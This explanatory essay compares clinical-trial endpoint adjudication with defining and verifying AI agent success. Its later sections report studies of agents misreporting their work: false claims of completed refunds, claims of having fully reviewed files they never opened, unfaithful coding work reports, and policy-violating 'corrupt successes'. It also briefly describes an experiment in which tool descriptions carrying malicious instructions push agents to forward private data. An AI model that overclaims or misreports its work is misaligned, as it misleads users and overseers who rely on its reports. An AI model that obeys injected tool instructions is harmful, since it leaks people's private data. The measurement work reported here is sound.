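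Patients with a rejected hospitalisation mostly did no better afterwards than patients with a confirmed one, although they should have if committees were removing false alarms. In PARADIGM-HF, one of the largest of the seven trials, 36.7% of patients died after a confirmed hospitalisation and 36.4% after a rejected one, compared with 14.2% of patients with no reported heart failure hospitalisation. The clearest exception was ASTRONAUT, a smaller trial in which 30.0% died after a confirmed hospitalisation and 18.9% after a rejected one, but only 95 of its patients had a rejected hospitalisation.

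Any hospital stay may signal a higher risk of death for these patients, so similar death rates do not prove that the rejected cases were heart failure. The reasons for rejection are better evidence. In PARAGON-HF, another of the trials, nearly 92% of rejections were due to missing documentation. The charter required specific signs, symptoms and treatments, so the committee could not confirm an event if the hospital had not recorded them, even when the investigator's diagnosis was right.

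Discarding real events makes a trial less precise. Across the seven trials, using the investigators' count of hospitalisations instead of the committee's typically reduced the variance of the estimated effect by 24%, about as much as recording 30% more events would. For cardiovascular deaths, where committees rejected few cases, the committee's count usually gave the more precise estimate.

The lost precision mattered in PARAGON-HF. The trial compared the drug combination sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in 4,822 patients whose hearts pumped with normal or mildly reduced strength. Its endpoint combined cardiovascular deaths with hospitalisations for heart failure, including repeated ones. The FDA (2020) reported both results in a briefing document. By the committee's count, the rate of events on the combination was 0.87 times the rate on valsartan alone (0.75 to 1.01), and the trial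 narrowly missed its target. The investigators' count gave a ratio of 0.84 (0.74 to 0.97), which would have met the target.

The medical news site MDedge reports that the investigators' count included 226 extra hospitalisations for heart failure in the sacubitril/valsartan group and 290 extra in the comparison group. If these had nothing to do with heart failure, they should have split about evenly between the groups. The imbalance suggests that at least some were real events of the kind the drug prevents, although repeated stays by the same patients make a chance imbalance more likely.

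The FDA's staff wrote that adjudication is of questionable value in a blinded trial with expert investigators. They also objected to classifying every case as a yes or a no, and suggested giving "partial credit" according to the strength of the evidence. When experts later reassessed the hospitalisations, assigning each a probability of being for heart failure, the result was again nominally significant.

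However, both of these analyses came after the planned one had missed its target, and choosing between several counts gives a trial several chances to succeed. The advisers still voted 12 to 1 that the data supported the drug's use in these patients, according to Novartis (2020), which makes the drug.

### The dispute over PLATO

In the PLATO trial, the committee's count made the drug ticagrelor look better. The trial compared ticagrelor, made by AstraZeneca, with the older drug clopidogrel in 18,624 patients with a recent heart attack or unstable angina. After a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor had died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 11.7% on clopidogrel.

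The committee's own paper, *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*, compares the two counts of heart attacks:

| Who counted | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 580 | 618 | 0.88 (0.78 to 1.00) |
| Committee | 610 | 689 | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95) |

The committee's result is statistically significant, while the investigators' falls just short. According to the paper, the committee found more heart attacks because it reviewed suspected cases flagged by blood tests as well as those that investigators reported. The paper describes the two results as similar, which is fair given how much their intervals overlap.

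This explains why the total rose, but less clearly why it rose by 30 on ticagrelor and 71 on clopidogrel. If the missed heart attacks had been split between the groups in the same proportion as the committee's full count, about 47 of the 101 would have been on ticagrelor. But the increases are net figures, so they don't show how many verdicts the committee changed in each direction. That makes it hard to judge how much of the imbalance could be chance.

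The best-known criticism uses a different count. Victor Serebruany, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University who sued AstraZeneca over the trial in 2012, alleged that the committee added 45 heart attacks to the clopidogrel group and none to the ticagrelor group. Doshi (2024) confirmed the numbers from FDA records in *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*. Investigators had reported heart attacks in 504 patients on ticagrelor and 548 on clopidogrel, and after adjudication the figures were 504 and 593. These figures include only heart attacks that counted towards the trial's main endpoint, which excluded silent ones, while the committee's totals of 610 and 689 include all heart attacks. The ticagrelor figure could also have stayed at 504 because additions and rejections cancelled out, as they did for heart attacks in GLASSY.

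Doshi also examined 20 deaths whose cause the committee could not agree on. Of these, 17 were in the clopidogrel group. In six of the 20, the final classification reversed the investigator's judgment on whether the death counted towards the main endpoint, and all six reversals favoured ticagrelor. If each reversal had been equally likely to favour either drug, the chance of all six favouring ticagrelor would have been 1 in 64. Six deaths are far too few to account for the trial's result, but Doshi argues that the imbalance among the 20 raises the possibility of unblinding. Ticagrelor causes more bleeding and breathlessness than clopidogrel, so a patient's file could have contained clues to the treatment, though nobody has shown that it did.

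The trial's leaders, Robert Harrington and Lars Wallentin, have rejected the criticism for years and accused their critics of using evidence selectively. The US Department of Justice investigated and closed the case in 2014. A spokesperson told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join Serebruany's lawsuit. Neither the trial's leaders nor the heads of the committee answered Doshi's requests for comment, and AstraZeneca said it had nothing to add to its earlier statement.

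*Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* (Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller reanalysis that uses the FDA's file of 10,704 adjudicated events. Its most important comparison comes from earlier FDA reviews. With the investigators' verdicts, the hazard ratio for the main endpoint was 0.92 and not statistically significant (P = 0.095). With the committee's verdicts, it was 0.84 (0.77 to 0.92), a much larger shift than the average in the Cochrane review.

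The rest of their case is weaker. They report that the committee disagreed with the sites on 211 of the 1,878 events in the main endpoint, and that 139 of these decisions favoured ticagrelor and 72 clopidogrel. But 1,878 is the committee's final total, so it apparently excludes events the committee rejected, and those rejections could have favoured either drug.

Some of the paper's statistics cannot be right. It reports a ratio of 2.31 for heart attacks, with an interval from 2.79 to 43.94, and a ratio of 1.37 for stroke, with an interval from 2.66 to 63.28, so both estimates fall outside their own intervals. It also gives the odds of such an imbalance arising by chance as 1 in 485 trillion. If each of the 211 decisions were equally likely to favour either drug, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be a few in a million, which is still very small but far larger than the printed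 figure.

Serebruany and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the committee was unblinded or biased. Across all events in the file, the committee's disagreements with the sites were nearly balanced, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 favouring clopidogrel. The critics have interests of their own. Serebruany owns the company that funded the analysis, has taken consulting fees from the makers of both drugs, and is listed as an inventor on a patent application for a use of prasugrel, a competing drug. His co-author Thomas Marciniak had recommended against approving ticagrelor when he reviewed it for the FDA.

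The dispute extends to how the trial's sites were monitored. Ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel in the United States, Russia, Georgia and Israel, the four countries where outside firms did all the site monitoring. AstraZeneca did at least some of it elsewhere. The company attributed the American result to higher doses of aspirin, and the trial's leaders cite a statistical analysis that found no reason to suspect the monitoring. Doshi found that this analysis had not directly compared the two kinds of site and that its lead author was AstraZeneca's former chief statistician.

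Several later studies also did not find the advantage that PLATO reported. Eric Bates, a cardiologist who helped write the US treatment guidelines and now wants them reappraised, attributes this to better care, which has left fewer events to prevent.

PLATO's main result therefore depended on its committee, but the evidence does not establish whether the committee's count or the investigators' was more accurate. The committee may have found real heart attacks that investigators missed, or something in its process may have favoured ticagrelor. A new blinded review of the original files, covering the cases where the verdict changed, would be needed to tell which.

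### Why biased assessors and ineffective committees are compatible

The Cochrane review measured something different from the paired assessments by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, which always compared a blinded assessor with an unblinded one. In most of the Cochrane trials, both the site assessors and the committee were blinded, so a ratio near 1 is expected even if unblinded assessors are strongly biased.

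The remaining 12 Cochrane trials did have unblinded site assessors, but in 10 of them the assessors also chose which cases the committee reviewed. Suppose that a drug has no effect and that 100 patients in each of two equal groups have a heart attack. Unblinded investigators report all 100 in the control group but only 80 in the drug group. The committee rejects 10% of the reports from each group because the records are incomplete, which leaves 90 and 72. By either count, the drug appears to prevent a fifth of heart attacks. The committee reaches the same wrong result as the investigators because it reviews only the cases they reported, and their reporting was biased. Only a search for unreported events could reveal the missing 20.

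The outcomes also differ, because large trials with committees mostly count events such as strokes and heart attacks, which require less judgement than the ratings that showed the strongest bias in the paired assessments. Hata and colleagues add that a committee may have little to correct when sites are well chosen and investigators are experienced. Investigators may also take more care when they know a committee will check their reports, and comparing their counts with the committee's would not show that benefit.

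Errors that favour one treatment are more likely to change a trial's result than errors that fall equally on both groups. The stroke review describes simulations of how many patients investigators would have to misclassify before adjudication changed the result. When the errors favoured one treatment, misclassifying about 2% to 6% of patients was enough. When the errors fell equally on both groups, in a trial of 5,000 patients where a fifth had an event, investigators had to misclassify 65% of the events, or about 13% of all patients. A bias affecting about 3% of patients, the median in the paired assessments, could therefore change the result of an open trial.

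## What counts as success, and when must it be defined?

An adjudication committee applies a definition someone else wrote, so careful, blinded reviewers can still produce a misleading result if the definition is poor. Trials often borrow established definitions. Most of the heart failure trials that Wandel and colleagues analysed used definitions close to those in 2008 FDA guidance.

Investigators write the definition before the trial starts because anyone who has seen the results could choose a definition that favours one treatment. The definition also determines what evidence hospitals need to collect. In *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial*, a committee went back over cases of blocked arteries in a trial of the leukaemia drug ponatinib. The committee had clear rules, including one for when to count two events within 48 hours of each other as one, but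 it had to rely on the trial's database because no other records were available.

### Sudden death in the Anturane trial

The Anturane Reinfarction Trial tested sulfinpyrazone, a gout drug sold as Anturane, in people who had survived a heart attack about a month earlier. Its first report, in 1978, covered 1,475 patients followed for an average of 8.4 months. The annual rate of cardiac death was 4.9% on the drug and 9.5% on placebo. For sudden cardiac death, the rates were 2.7% and 6.3%.

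The FDA declined to approve the drug for this use, and two of its officials, Robert Temple and Gordon Pledger, published the reasons in 1980. They considered the classification of deaths unreliable and argued that the apparent effect on sudden death depended on it. They also objected to the exclusion of some deaths. The organisers had removed 71 patients after randomisation for not meeting the entry criteria. Ten of them had died on the drug and four on placebo. When all patients were included, 74 had died on the drug and 89 on placebo by the end of the trial, a difference that chance could easily explain.

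The trial's defenders reasonably argued that including patients who should never have joined, or who had stopped taking the drug, can hide a real effect. But this justifies excluding them only if the exclusion rules are in place before anyone knows who has died.

Sudden death is also an imperfect substitute for death from a rhythm disturbance. *Classification of deaths after myocardial infarction as arrhythmic or nonarrhythmic* describes 45 deaths and cardiac arrests in another trial. Classifying them by the timing of symptoms alone gave a different cause from the committee's in 12 cases (27%). Reviewers disagreed most often about patients with long-standing heart failure, because it was hard to tell when the final episode had begun.

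### Two definitions of a heart attack in EXCEL

The EXCEL trial compared stents with bypass surgery in 1,905 patients with a narrowed left main coronary artery. Its endpoint combined death, stroke and heart attack. Both procedures can damage heart muscle, so the investigators had to decide how much damage counted as a heart attack.

The trial's protocol required a large rise in CK-MB, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and set the same threshold for both procedures. The Universal Definition, a widely used international standard, accepts smaller rises but also requires other evidence, such as a scan or a change in the heart's electrical trace. Its thresholds differ between the two procedures. The two definitions gave opposite results for heart attacks caused by the procedures:

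| Definition | Stents | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| EXCEL's protocol | 34 of 935 (3.6%) | 56 of 923 (6.1%) |
| Universal Definition | 37 of 935 (4.0%) | 20 of 923 (2.2%) |

The choice of definition also affected the main comparison. By the protocol's definition, 22.0% of stent patients and 19.2% of surgery patients had died or had a stroke or heart attack within five years, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the Universal Definition, stent patients did worse, according to Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL analysis supports protocol definition of procedural myocardial infarction*. Blinding could not have settled which definition to use, because a committee could have applied either one correctly.

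The investigators had a good reason for their choice. The EXCEL leadership (2020) explained that after surgery, bandages make electrical traces of the heart harder to get, pain from the incision masks chest pain, and patients almost never have scans of their arteries. A definition that requires such evidence could therefore miss more heart attacks after surgery than after stents.

The dispute was mainly about reporting. The protocol listed the Universal Definition as a secondary measure, but the trial's main papers left it out. David Taggart, the surgeon who chaired the trial's surgical committee, removed his name from the five-year paper, mainly over how it presented deaths. He had earlier alleged that the definition changed partway through the trial, which the trial's leadership denied. Taggart (2020) argued in *Response by David Taggart, MD, PhD to the EXCEL Statement* that omitting the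 second definition amounted to changing the definition.

The leadership replied that the Universal Definition relies on troponin, another protein, which hospitals had measured in only a minority of patients. Taggart pointed out that the definition allows CK-MB when troponin is unavailable. The investigators later published an analysis that used troponin where they had it, for about half of the patients, and CK-MB for the rest. This supports Taggart's view that they could have reported a result. But the leadership's concern about mixing the tests was also fair, because the difference between stents and surgery was not significant when the analysis used troponin alone.

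The investigators still prefer their own definition. Heart attacks that met it predicted later cardiovascular death about equally after both procedures, while those that met the Universal Definition predicted it strongly after surgery but not after stents. But the surgical estimate rests on only 20 heart attacks. In *How should procedure-related myocardial infarction be defined, and does it matter?* (2020), Gregg Stone, who led the trial, calls the choice of definition a "make or break" decision. Definitions can differ even more than they did in EXCEL. In *Impact of myocardial injury after coronary artery bypass grafting on long-term prognosis*, 49.5%, 2.9% or 2.6% of the same patients had a heart attack, depending on the definition.

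A trial also needs to define in advance what counts as a difference between treatments. Taggart noted that EXCEL's three-year analysis tested whether stents were worse by less than 4.2 percentage points, while the five-year analysis tested for any difference. The five-year difference was 2.8 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 6.5, which includes both no difference and differences larger than the original 4.2-point limit.

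In 2022, a joint panel of European cardiologists and surgeons preferred to compare stents with surgery using an endpoint of death, stroke and heart attack. The endpoint excluded heart attacks caused by the procedure, which were the disputed outcome.

### Four definitions of an agent's success

People who judge agents face a similar choice. Suppose a shop asks an agent to repair its refund page, which ignores discount codes. The agent's repair works for orders with one code but not for orders with two. Whether it succeeded depends on the definition:

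| Definition of success | Verdict on the repair |
|---|---|
| Correct end state | Fail: the page still miscalculates some refunds |
| Passed tests | Pass: the shop's tests only cover orders with one code |
| Accepted by an expert | Fail: the engineer finds the missing case and wants the code rewritten |
| User satisfied | Pass: the shop's manager tries one order and it works |

The manager could change the verdict a week later, when a customer with two codes complains. The tests could also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests written to check one particular change can reject other valid solutions.

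### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

Researchers have measured the gap between passing tests and satisfying an expert. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. As Epoch AI explains, the agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the original repair. A program then runs one set of tests to check that the agent's repair fixed the problem and another to check that existing functions still work.

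For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written for 95 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each change.

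The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

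The human baseline is uncertain because a sample of 47 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 55% to 81%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its intervals, but even with a baseline of 55%, its figures imply a gap of about 16 points.

Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's coding standards, and others because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of them.

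These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the changes had passed tests. The study is strong evidence that passing tests and expert acceptance were different endpoints for these models, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is today.

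### Correct results that broke the rules

An agent can also reach the correct end state in an unacceptable way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026). Advani notes in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) that a corrupt success cannot also be a false success, because the end state is correct.

Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench's simulated shop and airline, with four attempts at each task. A judge model, GPT-5, then read each transcript alongside the company's policy and the task's correct answer. It checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A successful attempt still counted as a success only if it passed all six checks.

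| Agent and setting | Success by τ-bench | Success after the six checks | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks changed the models' ranking as well as their success rates. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking under τ-bench's definition of success, but a lower one after the checks.

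GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models being judged, so it might have been lenient towards itself. To test the judge, the researchers manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline setting and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. This is good evidence that most of the violations the judge found were real, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed, or whether it missed more in its own runs.

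The range of 27% to 78% also depends on a strict definition, under which one unanswered question disqualifies an attempt just as a forbidden refund does. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk instead. Many of the violations were false statements about the policy, which can mislead a customer even if the agent's actions were allowed. A company that counted only forbidden actions would get a lower figure from the same transcripts.

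### A charter for the refund request

In the tablet case, the customer wanted the $989.70 refunded to a credit card, which was against the shop's policy. This case shows what a charter for an agent's task might contain. The time limit below is only an example.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Case | One customer's request about one order, including any repeat contacts about it. |
| Endpoint | The shop has registered the return, and $989.70 has reached the gift card used for the purchase or another one already in the customer's profile. If the customer declines both options, success means an unchanged order and an accurate explanation of the policy. |
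| Required evidence | The order before and after the task, the payment record, the policy in force that day and the full trajectory. The agent's own report of a refund is not enough. If the payment record is missing, the verdict is "cannot assess". |
| Partial success | The agent has registered the return correctly, but the money has not arrived by the deadline. Count these cases separately. |
| Harm on the way | Record all harm, whatever the outcome. A forbidden refund, a change without the customer's consent or the disclosure of another person's data rules out success. A minor misstatement that the agent corrects does not. |
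| Time of assessment | Check the order when the agent stops and the payment 14 days later. The customer's silence is not evidence of success. |
| Changes | Apply a new definition only to later requests, and report results under both definitions during the changeover. |

The endpoint has to include a proper refusal as a success. Otherwise an agent that follows the policy would fail whenever a customer insists on a forbidden refund. The shop can record the customer's satisfaction separately.

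Partial success needs its own category because the threshold for success can change the result. METR's maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable. When METR counted changes rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable as successes, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers fell from 35 points to 24. This partial credit measures how much of the work is complete, whereas the partial credit FDA staff suggested for PARAGON-HF reflected how certain reviewers were that an event had occurred.

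The same behaviour should also get the same verdict whichever agent produced it. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found that their own experiment broke this rule. They were testing whether malicious instructions in an agent's tool descriptions could make it forward private data. Their grading program could record a successful attack only when these instructions were present, so the same authorised behaviour could count as harmless in one condition and as an attack in the other. After they removed the condition from the grading rules, 58 supposed attacks or attempts turned out to be authorised work, leaving three transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding.

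One proposed test would suit the refund charter. The recorded behaviour stays fixed, only the label for the condition changes (for refunds, the agent's name), and the definition is rejected if the verdict changes. A definition can pass this test and still be wrong. When two blinded reviewers judged 96 of the cases, they agreed with each other but disagreed with the corrected written rules on four borderline ones. A shop could look for similar gaps by trying its charter on old requests before using it.

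### Tasks that need no committee

Some outcomes need no expert judgement. The Danish trial described in *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* counts a death if it appears in the civil register, and an unplanned procedure to reopen an artery if it appears in the medical record. The committee reviews only selected suspected events.

Many agent tasks are comparable, such as changing an address, cancelling a booking or moving a file. A program can check these if someone has listed every acceptable end state and the agent cannot alter the record. The list is easy to get wrong. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate solutions, including cases where a solution passed one automatic check but was penalised by another. They also found accidental successes, where the simulated customer ended the conversation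 before the agent could carry out an action it had just agreed to.

Programs can check some procedures too. *MANTRA* (2026) converts written manuals into automatic checks on the trajectory, such as whether an agent changed data too early. It tested six models on 285 tasks, five times each, and none followed the procedures at a very high rate. A shop could use similar checks to confirm that an agent got consent before issuing a refund, and leave only ambiguous replies to a reviewer.

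Success is hard to define for other tasks, such as research reports, business advice and the design of a large program, because they have many good answers or their value only becomes clear later. Experts also apply unwritten standards, which Cao and colleagues say their method cannot assess. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, so even an expert's approval is an unstable endpoint without agreed criteria.

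People can often still define success for parts of such tasks. For a research report, a company could require that every cited source exists and supports the claim attached to it. Experts could separately rate the report's usefulness, and rate human-written reports the same way for comparison.

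## How often do agents report success they have not achieved?

Once a company has defined success, the easiest way to count it is to rely on the agent's own reports. But an agent may report a false success, such as a refund that does not appear in the shop's records. It may also overclaim, for example by issuing the correct refund but adding that it checked the customer's earlier orders, when its trajectory shows it never opened them. Both differ from an honest failure, in which the agent writes that it could not issue the refund. The task still fails, but the customer knows that the problem remains.

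Published rates also use different denominators. If an agent completes 90 of 100 refunds and reports all 100 as complete, it has misreported 100% of its failures, but only 10% of its reports of success are false. A shop deciding how far to trust a report of success needs the second figure, because the first describes only what the agent does when it fails.

### Customer service and computer tasks

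Advani looked for false successes in 9,876 published runs by eight models on τ²-bench's simulated customer service tasks. The end state was wrong in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, treating phrases such as "all set" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure. This gave 616 false successes (36%), 753 honest failures (44%) and 361 unclear cases (21%). A manual check of 200 cases matched the sorting 91.5% of the time.

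| Type of task | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 1 in 10 |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% to 48% | About 1 in 10 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 1 in 270 |

If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the claims in the airline and shop tasks were false.

In those tasks only the agent could change the record. In the telecom tasks, which include repairing a faulty device, the simulated customer could also check the result. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check, which would be a strong argument for independent verification. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, and the 3% rests on 15 cases in one domain. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but other differences between telecom and the other tasks might.

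The models also differed widely. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these cases it mostly gave reasons why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani also reports a rate of 75.8% on AppWorld, a test of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. That figure is dated, since it comes from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. It also covers only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, and leaves out 3,120 runs that ended without any report.

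A comparison of two agents shows how much the denominator matters. According to *CURA* (2026), a paper on monitoring computer-use agents, qwen3.7-plus solved 290 of 361 tasks and the smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 113.

| | qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| False claims | 64 | 118 |
| False claims as a share of all claims | 19% | 55% |
| False claims as a share of failures | 90% | 48% |
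| Admissions of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims were more reliable because it failed less often. When it did fail, it almost always claimed success and never admitted failure. *CURA* attributes its never admitting failure to greater capability, but comparing two models from different developers can't establish that, because differences in training could explain it equally well.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

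An agent can reach a correct result and still overstate the work it did, which a check of the end state cannot detect. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) therefore compares agents' reports with their trajectories. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five reviews of 100 to 519 files each: a security audit, an infrastructure check, a decision on whether to release payment software, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next stretch of work. The agent had to write a one-page brief and explain what its review covered.

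The researchers tested twelve models, running each one 20 times on every task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their developers' own software, and each set of files was small enough for these models to process at once. The researchers did not tell the models to cheat, and they did not break any tools. They planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers.

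In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread. The report was misleading in 622 of these runs (80.4%) because the agent either falsely claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and named the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

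| What the agent read and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claim did not cause the misses. Their miss rate was higher partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. Finding a defect depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the others. An overclaim is harmful because it gives the user no reason to look again.

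The test counts a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. Because this criterion is so lenient, the 67.9% underestimates incomplete reading, and the test misses some overclaims. For example, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of their lines, and the test counted this as a complete review. Among all the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

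The 80.4% figure, however, depends on counting silence as misleading. An agent can reasonably search a large set of files without opening each one, and a reader may or may not assume that it read everything. Counting only explicit false claims lowers the figure to 52.8% and changes how the models compare. Grok-4.6 made such claims in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but in another 65.9% it did not mention that the review was incomplete.

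Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each incomplete review admitted the gap, left it out or denied it. It had the agent's report and a list of the files the agent had and had not opened, so its task was fairly narrow. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts matched for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had denied the gap or left it out, which barely affects the 80.4%. But a judge can repeat the same mistake eight times, so this measures consistency, not accuracy. The judge also came from the same developer as three of the models, and a shared style or assumptions could have made it more lenient towards them.

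The choice of tasks probably matters more than either of these. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made the sets of files large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and other work may produce far fewer false reports.

A second experiment, with 1,200 runs by six of the models, tested whether sharing the reading would help. When agents had to delegate parts of the review to other agents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. Yet misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because far more reviews were complete. A user who depends on the reports would be better off with delegation,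 even though the agents were less likely to admit a gap when one remained.

### Reports from everyday software work

Evidence from everyday use comes mostly from programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports against the agents' records. Each report came from a different session in SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers had agreed to make public. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records established.

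This definition covers more than false successes and overclaims, and some of the errors in the collection were small. One agent wrote that a list had grown to 14 items when it had grown to 10. In a more serious case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project. A reviewer who looked only at the tests would have accepted the report.

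One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, a weaker method than the independent votes many adjudication committees use. Yang and colleagues also warn that their 37% is not an estimate for all coding agents. The developers in their sample were early adopters working on public projects.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Users have little reason to challenge a report that is too modest, so this figure does not show what share of all agent errors are overstatements. Resolving a disputed report took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, though some took much longer.

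*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions, including those in SWE-chat. It used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This share grew over time while the overall rate of problems fell, so false reports may not have become more common, as other problems may have declined faster. The count excludes false reports that developers either missed or corrected without comment.

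*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) extracted 6,623 descriptions of failures from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. Agents had misrepresented their actions, tools, surroundings or sources in 17.3% of the descriptions, and 10.3% of all the descriptions concerned actions that the agent had not taken as reported. One user found that an agent had not changed one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. The posts cover only failures that users noticed, and users may miss the most serious cases.

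The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure. The kinds that users considered most severe tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice, including false reports of actions. Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common each kind is, since the ranking of failures by number of posts had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many of the surveyed users had experienced them.

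### What laboratories measure

AI developers have begun to test models for false reports of success before release, and they publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 cards include scores for false claims of completion and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the unwanted behaviours found in coding work.

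Newer models appear to misreport their work less often. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commercial analysis of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, gives a rate of dishonest code summaries of 4.6% for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model was less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim to have completed a task. But it also described the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because the model more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

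A low rate on a developer's test may not carry over to other work. Fable 5, the model with 4.6% dishonest code summaries, falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. Both figures can be right, because summarising code is a different task from reporting how much of a long review was completed. But a company that used the first figure to predict the second would badly underestimate it. Developers also choose the tests in their own system cards, as if a drug company chose both the endpoint and the assessor for its own trial.

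### The agent as an unblinded investigator

Like an unblinded investigator, an agent that reports on its own work can judge the results too favourably. In the 2012 review of paired assessments, unblinded assessors counted 26% fewer treatment failures than blinded ones. The agents in τ²-bench reported success in 36% of their failures. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a net figure in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

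Agents also err in both directions when reporting their own results, though not equally. On the computer tasks in *CURA*, qwen3.7-plus claimed success in 90% of its failures and did not claim it in about 8% of its successes. These are its false-positive and false-negative rates as an assessor of its own work.

Comparisons between agents are most distorted when the agents have different false-positive rates, a problem called differential misclassification. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 refunds correctly and report success on all 80. One also reports success in 13% of its failures and the other in 79%, the lowest and highest rates that Advani found. The first agent's reports give a success rate of about 83%, and the second's give about 96%. A shop that relied on these reports would choose the second agent, even though both completed the same number of refunds and the second's reports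 are less trustworthy.

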